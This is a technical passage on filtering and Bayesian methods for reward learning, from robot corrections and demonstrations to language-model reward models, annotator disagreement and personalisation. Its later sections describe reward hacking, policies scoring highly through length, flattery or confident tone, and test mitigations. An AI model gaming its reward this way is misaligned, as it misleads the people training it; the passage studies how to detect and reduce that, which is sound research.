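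These measures don't show whether the covariance was right, and a user who corrects only part of the error should make the filter overconfident. Suppose the true weight is 1, the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, V = 1, and the feature count equals the weight. If each correction closes 30% of the gap between the current path and the ideal one, the mean after ten corrections is 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.30. After 100 corrections the mean is 0.72 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so the true weight is 2.8 standard deviations from the mean. The mean is still approaching the true weight, because a user who sees the ideal path makes no correction. But the covariance shrinks as if each correction closed the whole gap, so a robot that relied on it would stop being cautious too early.

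### Treating a correction as a comparison

We can avoid this bias by assuming only that the user prefers the corrected path to the original. The correction then becomes an ordinary preference label with y = 1. For a linear reward with β = 1, the gradient g is φ(ξ_h) − φ(ξ), and the Bernoulli version of the filter gives

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + \Sigma_{\text{new}}\,(1-p)\,[\phi(\xi_h) - \phi(\xi)]$$

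This is the perceptron update again, with Σ_new(1 − p) as the learning rate. A partial correction is still an improvement, so the label is still right. The update needs no planner, and backpropagation computes g for a neural network, so PreferenceEKF could learn from corrections without new mathematics. However, the label doesn't record how far the user moved the robot, and a small correction usually gives a small g and therefore little information.

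*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) tests this conversion on 876 corrections that 120 people made to a real robot arm. The value network has two hidden layers of 64 units, like Zhou and Biyik's standard network, but Wang trains it on the whole training set instead of one correction at a time. Comparing each corrected path with the planned one as a whole gave an average error of 0.70 in inferring where the person wanted the robot to go (KL divergence; lower is better). Comparing them at 30 matched points along their length reduced the error to 0.07.

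The timing of a correction is also informative. Wang assumes that the robot's behaviour gets worse at every step until the person intervenes, and turns each pair of neighbouring steps into a comparison. A network trained on these comparisons predicted the time left before the next intervention with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds for one trained on the 30 matched points. Most versions did about as well on people not in the training data, so a reward learned from earlier users might be a good starting mean for a filter.

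The 30 comparisons come from one correction, so a filter should not treat them as 30 independent labels. If the comparisons have similar gradients, treating them as independent would add about 30 times too much precision. Wang averages the log-likelihood over the comparisons when scoring possible goals, and a filter can do the same by multiplying V by 30.

The noise may also differ between parts of a correction. *BEE* (2026), which trains robot policies partly from human corrections, found that people corrected some joints of a robot arm consistently and others erratically. It gives more weight to the joints where it predicts consistent corrections. The equivalent in Losey and O'Malley's filter is a V with a separate entry for each feature, and these entries could also depend on the situation.

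No choice of V helps when a correction has several explanations. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. They let the person move the objects while the robot's motion stays fixed. In one test, a cup stood beside the laptop, and only the laptop mattered. None of the models learned this from corrections to the robot, but one learned it from edits that moved the laptop. The researchers generated these edits themselves, so we don't know how ordinary users would behave.

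None of these models tracks uncertainty, but a filter would show the problem in its covariance. If every correction changes the laptop and cup features together, the variance of their sum shrinks but the variance of their difference does not. The robot could then choose a scene where the two objects are apart, or ask the user to move one. This works only for features that the reward model already has.

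### Why demonstrations are harder

A demonstration is also a choice, but from every path the expert could have taken instead of from two. Ghanem and colleagues train a neural network that gives each path τ a cost c_θ(τ), the negative of its reward, and assume that the expert follows a path with probability

$$p(\tau) = \frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} e^{-c_\theta(\tau')}$$

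With two possible paths, this is the Bradley–Terry model and Z has only two terms, but over all possible paths Z has far too many terms to compute. Z is usually estimated by drawing N paths from a policy q and averaging the weights $e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}/q(\tau)$. The loss contains the logarithm of that average, which doesn't split into one term per sample. But a recursive method needs a loss that is a sum, so it can add a term for each new observation without recomputing the old ones.

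Jensen's inequality, the standard way to move a logarithm inside an average, gives a lower bound on the loss here, and minimising a lower bound guarantees nothing about the loss itself. Ghanem and colleagues use a variant that gives an upper bound if every weight y_j lies between two positive numbers a and b:

$$\log \frac1N\sum_j y_j \;\le\; \frac1N\sum_j \log y_j + \log\frac{(a+b)^2}{4ab}$$

After dropping the terms that they treat as constant, they are left with

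$$L = \sum_i \big[c_\theta(\tau_i^{\text{demo}}) - c_\theta(\tau_i^{\text{samp}})\big]$$

This moment-matching loss lowers the cost of the expert's behavior and raises the cost of the current policy's. With a linear cost function, its gradient is the difference between their feature counts, as in the Preference Perceptron.

The bound can be very loose. The last term in the inequality is 3.2 when the largest weight is 100 times the smallest, and 12.4 when it is a million times the smallest. The new loss also has no minimum when the expert's average cost is below the policy's, because multiplying all costs by ten makes the loss ten times more negative. The log Z term in the original loss prevents this. Ghanem and colleagues add a penalty on how far the weights move between steps, which serves the same purpose as process noise.

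### A recursion for a neural cost function

The method takes one Newton step for each new observation. With U as the process noise, ∇c as the gradient of the cost with respect to the weights and ∇²c as its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, the update is

$$P_i = \Big[(P_{i-1} + U)^{-1} + \nabla^2 c(\tau_i^{\text{demo}}) - \nabla^2 c(\tau_i^{\text{samp}})\Big]^{-1}$$

$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} - P_i\,\big[\nabla c(\tau_i^{\text{demo}}) - \nabla c(\tau_i^{\text{samp}})\big]$$

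P replaces the covariance. After each update, a planner simulates many random action sequences and computes a policy for the new cost. The next sample comes from that policy.

The main experiments use simulated control tasks, with 12 runs each and scores scaled so that the expert gets 1. The method scored 0.993 on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. On MountainCar it scored 0.68, against 0.253 for the best rival. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it effectively tied with the best rival, 0.803 to 0.799. In the first version of the paper, which gives unscaled rewards for Hopper, SQIL, another rival, was ahead by 257 to 221. In a separate task with five runs, a target had to infer the reward of a radar that was tracking it. The method's average reward was 925, against 423 for the best rival.

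Some of the lead may come from more frequent updates. The rivals made 10 to 15 passes of updates at the end of each episode, while the recursive method updated its weights at every step, or 150 to 200 times per episode on most tasks. The revised version, which Ghanem and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, includes a streaming test in which the rivals also update after every expert sample:

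| Method | CartPole, usual training | CartPole, streaming | HalfCheetah, usual training | HalfCheetah, streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.93 | 0.74 | −0.52 | 0.02 |
| GCL | 0.92 | 0.84 | −0.23 | 0.10 |
| AIRL | 0.95 | 0.81 | −0.54 | 0.01 |
| ML-IRL | | 0.49 | | 0.14 |
| Recursive method | | 0.99 | | 0.49 |

Streaming made the competing methods worse on CartPole and better on HalfCheetah, a running task. The recursive method scored highest on both, but its HalfCheetah score has a standard deviation of 0.59. If this test also used 12 runs, the recursive method's lead over ML-IRL on HalfCheetah is only about 1.3 standard errors.

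These experiments are also "online" only in a limited sense, because each method learns by replaying a single expert recording over many episodes, and the algorithm resets P at the start of each episode. The networks are small, with two hidden layers of 16 units, or one of 128 for the radar. They have a few hundred weights, which makes the full Hessian practical to compute. An episode took from 30 seconds to two minutes on a high-end GPU, and the competing methods' times were in the same range.

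### Why P is not a posterior covariance

The recursion adds one Hessian and subtracts another, so the resulting precision matrix can have negative eigenvalues. Suppose the cost is θ₁θ₂x, where x is a feature, and both weights have precision 1. If x is 0.5 higher for the expert than for the sample, the new precision matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. Its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, so the supposed variance in one direction has doubled. If x is 1.5 higher, one eigenvalue is −0.5, so the supposed variance in that direction is negative and the Newton step increases the loss.

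The ReLU networks used in these experiments make this worse. Their output is piecewise linear in any single weight, so the diagonal of the Hessian is zero almost everywhere. The difference between two of these Hessians also has a zero diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero, and every update with a nonzero difference reduces the precision in some direction. The total precision cannot rise, and process noise makes it fall. With the paper's settings, the average precision per weight starts at 100 and falls to 40 or less over a 150-step CartPole episode, provided P stays positive definite. In a real posterior, demonstrations would normally increase the precision.

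With a linear cost, both Hessians are zero and P grows by U at each step, whatever the expert does. Ghanem and colleagues say that P effectively acts as an adaptive learning rate, which I think describes it better than "uncertainty" does. The experiments don't test P as a measure of uncertainty, and it would be a poor basis for choosing which questions to ask or when to act cautiously.

The information was lost when the bound replaced log Z. For one demonstration, the exact curvature of the original loss is

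$$\nabla^2 c(\tau^{\text{demo}}) - \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla^2 c(\tau)\big] + \operatorname{Cov}\big[\nabla c(\tau)\big]$$

where the average and the covariance run over all paths, weighted by their probability under the current cost. The recursive method keeps the difference of Hessians and drops the covariance. The EKF for preference labels does the opposite. With only two paths, the covariance is p(1 − p)gg^⊤, exactly the precision that a label adds under Bernoulli noise, and the difference of Hessians is the term that the EKF drops because it averages to zero when the model is right.

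For larger networks, Ghanem and colleagues suggest approximations to the Hessian that need less computation, including Gauss–Newton. Gauss–Newton wouldn't help here because their loss is linear in the costs, which makes its Gauss–Newton curvature zero. The covariance of the gradients would work better, since it can't have negative eigenvalues. The planner already simulates between 500 and 3,500 action sequences at each step of the control tasks, so a program could estimate this covariance from them after reweighting each sequence by its probability under the current cost. Projecting the gradients onto a subspace would keep the matrix small. Ghanem and colleagues don't test such a filter.

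## Deciding whether filtering suits a language-model reward model

Engineers usually build a chatbot's reward model from a pretrained language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single score. The result often has eight billion weights, about 4,000 times as many as the largest network in PreferenceEKF's scaling tests. Zhou and Biyik write that it is unclear whether their approach will work for such reward models. Some versions of the filter need too much memory for models this large. For the others, the main question is whether they have any advantage over refitting on all the labels.

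### Storage for eight billion weights

| What the filter tracks | Numbers stored | Memory at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, full covariance | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | 128 exabytes |
| All weights, 200 dense subspace directions | 1.6 trillion | 3.2 terabytes |
| All weights, LO-FI with 10 columns | 88 billion | 176 gigabytes |
| 4.2 million adapter weights, 200 dense directions | 839 million | 1.7 gigabytes |
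| A last layer of 4,096 weights, full covariance | 17 million | 34 megabytes |

PreferenceEKF's projection matrix A would be 200 times as large as the language model, which takes 16 gigabytes. A program could regenerate random directions from a seed each time instead of storing them. Multiplying by A would still take 1.6 trillion multiplications, about as many as the model uses to read 200 tokens (words or pieces of words).

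Sampling is a bigger problem. Each sample of the subspace coordinates gives a different eight-billion-weight network, so scoring one response with 100 samples means running the language model 100 times. With a last-layer filter, the model runs once to produce 4,096 features, and each sample then needs only a dot product.

The fourth row of the table refers to low-rank adapters, small trainable matrices added to a frozen network. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has 65,536 weights, so adapting two such matrices in each of 32 layers takes 4.2 million. A subspace filter over these weights would fit on an ordinary GPU and could adjust the features as well as the final score. It would still need one run of the model per sample. Zhou and Biyik don't test this combination.

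### One-pass reward modelling

A close relative of the last-layer filter has already been run on models of this size by Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*. They assume that the reward is a linear function of fixed features, such as the activations that feed a language model's last layer. The gradient g is then the difference between the two responses' features. Their method, a form of online mirror descent, chooses the new weights by minimising

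$$(p-y)\,g^\top\theta + \frac{1}{2\eta}\,(\theta-\mu)^\top\big[\Lambda + \eta\,p(1-p)\,gg^\top\big](\theta-\mu)$$

The first term rewards moving in the direction that fits the new label, and the second penalises moving away from the current weights μ. The penalty is larger in directions that earlier labels have constrained, which the matrix Λ records. The minimum has a closed form:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + \eta\,\big[\Lambda + \eta\,p(1-p)\,gg^\top\big]^{-1}(y-p)\,g$$

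$$\Lambda_{\text{new}} = \Lambda + p^+(1-p^+)\,gg^\top$$

Here p⁺ is the probability recomputed with the new weights, and Λ starts at λ times the identity matrix. If the new weight vector is longer than a preset limit B, the method moves it back to the nearest allowed point.

Λ is the sum of the Hessians of all the losses so far, so we can read it as a precision matrix. If we set η = 1 and replace p⁺ with p, these equations become the EKF with Bernoulli noise.

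The look-ahead probability p⁺ matters most when the annotator picks an option to which the model gave a low probability. In the earlier example, the model predicted a 1% chance for option a and the annotator picked it. The EKF adds the curvature at the old mean, 0.010, to the precision. With η = 1, the one-pass method moves the weight by the same amount as the EKF but then adds 0.025 to the precision, because the curvature is greater at the new mean.

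The step size η makes a larger difference. Dividing the bracket by η shows that the method moves the weights as an EKF would if all earlier labels had provided only 1/η as much precision. Li and colleagues set η to 1.35 + BL, where L is the maximum length of a feature vector, to allow for the logistic loss flattening away from the point where the method measured its curvature. Because of this flattening, the proof can guarantee only that old labels constrain the weights 1/η as strongly as their recorded curvature suggests. The estimate is not meant to be a posterior mean. In the one-weight example with B = L = 1 and λ = 1, the first label moves the weight to 0.74, while the exact posterior mean is 0.41.

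### What the guarantee covers

Li and colleagues use a confidence region instead of a posterior. The region is an ellipsoid around the current weights, and Λ determines its shape. They prove that, with a chosen probability, the region contains the true weights at every step. This guarantee holds for any true weights with norm at most B, provided that the reward is linear in the features and annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. A posterior would also assign probabilities to the weights within the region, which a learner needs to average predictions or compute information gain.

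The theorem improves on earlier error bounds for maximum likelihood, which grow with κ, the largest value of 1/[p(1 − p)] among the allowed comparisons. The new bound is smaller by a factor of at least √κ. If the most one-sided comparison has p = 0.99, κ is about 101 and the factor is at least about 10. The improvement is in what the researchers could prove, so it doesn't mean one-pass estimates are ten times as accurate as a refit.

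The theorem's constants are also too large for the region to be useful as an error bar. With 4,096 features and B = L = 1, λ must be about 1.1 million, while one label adds at most 1 to the precision in any direction. After 30,000 labels, the region still includes every allowed setting of the weights. The theorem shows how the error shrinks as labels accumulate, but anyone running the method has to choose a much smaller λ and lose the formal guarantee.

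### What the language-model experiments tested

The time and memory needed per label don't grow with the number of earlier labels. For 4,096 features, updating the inverse of Λ takes roughly 34 million multiplications. Processing two 500-token responses with an eight-billion-weight model takes about eight trillion, so the update adds almost nothing to the total computation.

Li and colleagues nevertheless consider the exact update too expensive for large models and replace it in their experiments. They use the curvature of the current loss, add a damping term λ_t that grows during training, and solve for the step with the conjugate gradient method. For a single label, this approximation gives

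$$\big[\lambda_t I + p(1-p)\,gg^\top\big]^{-1}g = \frac{g}{\lambda_t + p(1-p)\,\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

The resulting update points along g, just like a plain gradient step. With a batch of labels, the method also uses the curvature within that batch, but the damping is the same in every direction, so it doesn't reflect which directions earlier labels constrained. The experiments therefore test one-pass training with a well-chosen step size and provide little evidence about accumulated precision.

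In one experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each learned from 6,400 comparisons in UltraFeedback, a dataset that covers question answering, summarisation and dialogue.

| Method | Llama accuracy | Llama time (s) | Qwen accuracy | Qwen time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, random pairs | 69.5% | 4,876 | 67.4% | 4,653 |
| Maximum likelihood, chosen pairs | 69.8% | 4,982 | 67.3% | 4,701 |
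| One-pass, random pairs | 69.0% | 1,456 | 66.8% | 1,312 |
| One-pass, chosen pairs | 70.4% | 1,489 | 67.1% | 1,325 |

The one-pass method took less than a third of the time and reached about the same accuracy. With random pairs, it was about half a point less accurate on both models, within the reported variation of 0.5 to 0.6. Choosing the pairs gained 1.5 points with Llama and 0.3 with Qwen.

Retraining on all labels so far after each new one would have meant processing 3,200 times as many labels as the one-pass method. The running times differed by a factor of only about 3.4, so the maximum-likelihood baseline must have retrained much less often.

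In theory, the learner should choose the pair with the largest uncertainty s about the reward difference. The experiments instead compare the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. This rule maximizes the predicted difference m, so its success with Llama doesn't show that the uncertainty estimates are useful.

In another experiment, with 30,000 randomly sampled comparisons, the one-pass method reached a lower loss and higher evaluation accuracy than maximum likelihood with SGD. A model refit to convergence would be a stronger baseline, since SGD may have needed more steps.

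### Refitting when the features are frozen

When the features don't change, a program can run the language model once on each response and save the features. The feature differences for 30,000 comparisons take up about half a gigabyte. One round of Newton's method on all the comparisons takes about 500 billion multiplications, as many as the language model uses to process 63 tokens. Ten rounds, which should be plenty, take about as much computation as scoring one long answer.

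This refit also provides a Laplace posterior without extra computation, because Newton's method already computes the precision matrix, and it avoids the errors that a filter accumulates. Speed was the filter's clearest advantage over the other methods in the robot experiments, but it is a weak reason to use a filter on the last layer of a language model.

The Laplace approximation also works with adapters. Engineers train the adapters as usual, then approximate the curvature of the loss with respect to their weights. Unlike a last-layer posterior, the resulting posterior includes some uncertainty about the features. The full covariance of 4.2 million adapter weights would fill 35 terabytes, so in practice the method needs a Kronecker or low-rank approximation. Each new batch of labels requires more gradient descent through the language model.

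### A Bayesian reward model trained in batches

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, put uncertainty in both the features and the final weights. Their model, BNRM, gives each response a set of non-negative activations $a_k$ and computes the reward as

$$r = \sum_k a_k v_k$$

where the non-negative weights $v_k$ are the same for all responses. Priors push most activations and weights towards zero. Training maximises the expected log-likelihood of the labels minus a penalty for moving away from these priors, and it also adjusts the language model underneath. This is variational inference, which turns finding an approximate posterior into an optimisation problem.

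Only the uncertainty in the shared weights $v_k$ should shrink as labels accumulate. The randomness in a response's activations represents ambiguity in the preference itself, so a learner that selects questions by total variance would keep selecting ones about ambiguous responses.

With 40,000 labels and a two-billion-weight Gemma model, BNRM raised accuracy from 68.8% to 74.2% on held-out comparisons and from 64.5% to 72.5% on RewardBench, a separate test set. On the same tests, an ensemble reached 69.9% and 65.2%, and InfoRM, a non-Bayesian method, reached 71.6% and 71.2%. BNRM raised the RewardBench accuracy of an already strong eight-billion-weight reward model only from 93.1% to 93.6%. It did particularly well with little data or many wrong labels. When trained on 1,000 examples, it matched the RewardBench accuracy of an ordinary model trained on 20,000.

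The results for policies trained with BNRM's rewards are less convincing. Duan and colleagues report that the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over eight benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 75.0%. But the eight individual scores for the original model average 67.5%, so the gain is 7.5 points instead of 12. Two thirds of that gain comes from one trivia test. For their second model, the individual scores average 62.1% before training and 62.3% after, and four of the five rival methods did better.

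Two expert judges preferred the trained Llama's answers in 51% of 50 pairs and the original model's in 31%. This suggests that training helped, but the comparison doesn't include a policy trained with an ordinary reward model.

### Exploration without a filter

A posterior can also guide which kinds of answers a language model tries next. Epistemic neural networks do this with an extra random input. Each value of that input gives a complete, plausible reward model, so a single network can stand in for an ensemble. Zhou and Biyik want to evaluate this approach because it focuses on joint predictions, meaning the probabilities of several answers together.

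Suppose one reward model predicts a 90% chance that option a is chosen in each of two comparisons, and another predicts 10% in each. The average prediction is 50% for both comparisons, but the two answers will agree 82% of the time. If the first model instead predicts 90% and 10%, and the second 10% and 90%, the averages are still 50%, but the answers will agree only 18% of the time. Ordinary calibration tests can't distinguish these cases. Each sample from a filter's posterior is a complete reward model, so a filter also makes joint predictions, and the same test would apply to it.

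Another approach explores without estimating uncertainty. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which the current policy produces two answers to a new prompt, an annotator compares them, and the reward model is refitted to the growing dataset. The loss includes a bonus for reward models under which some policy could score highly, so among models that fit the labels about equally well, training favours an optimistic one. The policy then tries the answers that this model rates highly. The method needs no covariance, but the old labels must be kept for refitting.

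### When the features go stale

Li and colleagues name fixed features as a limitation of their analysis, which a last-layer filter shares. As training changes the policy, its responses differ from one another in new ways. Early answers might differ mostly in accuracy, while later ones are all accurate but some flatter the user. If the frozen features hardly distinguish flattery from helpfulness, g will be close to zero for these pairs, so the predicted difference m and the uncertainty s will both be small.

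Selecting pairs by information gain will therefore skip these, as it does wherever the filter can't represent a difference. Having annotators compare random pairs from the current policy, and tracking the one-step-ahead log-likelihood on those pairs, can reveal the problem. If the log-likelihood falls towards −0.69 while annotators still agree with each other, the features are probably missing something.

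Retraining the network on new data can correct the features, but the old posterior was estimated for the features as they were before retraining. If a feature had a weight of 2 ± 0.1 and retraining makes it respond to length instead of accuracy, a filter that keeps the old posterior will reward length with the same small uncertainty.

Converting the posterior is easy only when the new features equal an invertible matrix $M$ times the old ones. The new mean is then $M^{-\top}\mu$ and the new covariance is $M^{-\top}\Sigma M^{-1}$. Otherwise, the reliable solution is to run the new network on the stored responses and refit the last layer. A team that discarded its labels can only increase the covariance or start again.

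### Annotators who disagree

A single reward function fitted to annotators who disagree ends up as a compromise between their preferences, as in the earlier example of speed and smoothness. A filter can also assign low uncertainty to that compromise.

Suppose two annotators compare pairs of answers that differ by one unit of brevity. One has a weight of 2 for brevity and picks the shorter answer 88% of the time. The other has a weight of −2 and picks the shorter answer 12% of the time. A filter that pools their labels will estimate a weight near zero. With a prior variance of 1, the posterior standard deviation after 100 labels is about 0.20, so the filter assigns high probability to weights near zero, even though brevity matters a lot to both annotators.

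Averaging the standardised innovation z separately for each annotator reveals the disagreement, giving about 0.76 for one and −0.76 for the other.

If the interface records who gave each label, the model can give each annotator a personal offset:

$$\theta_k = \theta_{\text{shared}} + \delta_k$$

With fixed features, the reward is still linear in all the weights, including the annotator offsets, so the posterior has one peak and the EKF still works. Giving each of ten annotators a full offset would require 45,056 weights and a covariance matrix of about two billion numbers. Limiting each offset to 50 directions reduces the matrix to 21 million numbers.

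The same idea could personalise a deployed chatbot. Each user's filter would start from the shared reward and track 50 coordinates. Its covariance would take 10 kilobytes at four bytes per number, so the covariances for a million users would take 10 gigabytes, and the system wouldn't have to keep their conversations. This is probably the best use for a filter at this scale, although none of the experiments here test it.

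If nobody records who gave each label, the model has to infer which group each answer came from. It fits the data equally well if the names of two groups are swapped, so the posterior has several peaks, which a single Gaussian cannot represent. Recording an annotator ID is much easier than using a more complicated filter.

Zhou and Biyik warn that their method may neglect minority preferences. If three quarters of the annotators have a weight of 2 for brevity and the rest have −2, the best single weight is about 0.8. A policy that maximises this reward gives everyone short answers. Refitting on all the labels would produce the same result, because it would still fit one reward function to all the annotators.

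### Posterior variance and reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy finds responses that the reward model scores highly but people don't like. Developers can try to prevent this by using a reward model that estimates its uncertainty and scoring each response as m − cs. Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the difference between the response's reward and a reference response's reward, and c sets the size of the penalty for uncertainty. Taking the difference cancels the arbitrary constant in the rewards. Li and colleagues use a similar penalty in their theory of learning from data that the learner didn't choose.

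Suppose the better answer in every labelled comparison was one unit more accurate and one unit longer. The labels then constrain the sum of the weights on accuracy and length, but not the difference between them. Let the sum have mean 2 and variance 0.1, and let the difference have mean 0 and variance 2. If a policy produces an answer that is five units longer than the reference and no more accurate, its predicted advantage is 5 with a standard deviation of 3.6, so with c = 2 the cautious score is about −2.2. The penalty outweighs the predicted advantage because length and accuracy always increased together in the labelled comparisons, which left the weight on length uncertain.

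A cautious score, such as the mean reward minus two standard deviations, fails if the network has only one feature for both accuracy and a confident tone. The labels then constrain that feature's weight well, so the deduction is small. If the weight has mean 2 and variance 0.1, an answer that raises the feature by five units through tone alone still gets a cautious score of 6.8. The variance also provides no protection when the annotators themselves prefer long answers, since more labels reduce the variance while reinforcing that preference. The filter's variance measures uncertainty about the weights of the features it tracks, but many reward hacks exploit missing features or biased labels.

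BNRM reduces some kinds of reward hacking. On a set of comparisons in which the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12. In another test, Duan and colleagues repeatedly picked the highest-scoring of many answers. As the number of answers grew, the ordinary reward model diverged from a separate "gold" reward model, while BNRM stayed aligned with it. They credit much of this to sparsity, which removes unhelpful features from the reward, so these results don't show that penalising variance would work as well.

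*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* reports that most work on reward hacking tests reward models on data like their training data, and that leading methods perform poorly on data that differs. A useful test of a filter would be to train policies with several values of c, collect new human comparisons of their answers, and check whether s is larger where the reward model is wrong. Zhou and Biyik leave using their posterior against reward hacking to future work.

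### Which method to choose

For a reward model with frozen features and stored labels, the best default is to refit the last layer and use a Laplace posterior. This takes little computation, and the stored labels make it possible to change the features later.

A last-layer filter suits systems that can't keep past labels, for example because the labels are private or the device has little memory, and personal preferences that change over time. With 4,096 features, it should use Bernoulli noise and the full covariance, because the covariance is small enough that approximating it further has little benefit. One-pass mirror descent suits the same situations if the worst-case analysis matters more than calibrated probabilities. Its large-model implementation is reasonable for fast training, but doesn't provide a posterior for choosing questions.

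When the features themselves need to improve, retraining with adapters is safer than filtering. BNRM is worth trying when the dataset is large and noisy and the main concern is that the reward model relies on length or style. For exploration, an ensemble of small reward heads on a shared language model is easier to build than a subspace filter over all eight billion weights. Asghari and colleagues have already used small reward networks to choose comparisons for a model of about that size.
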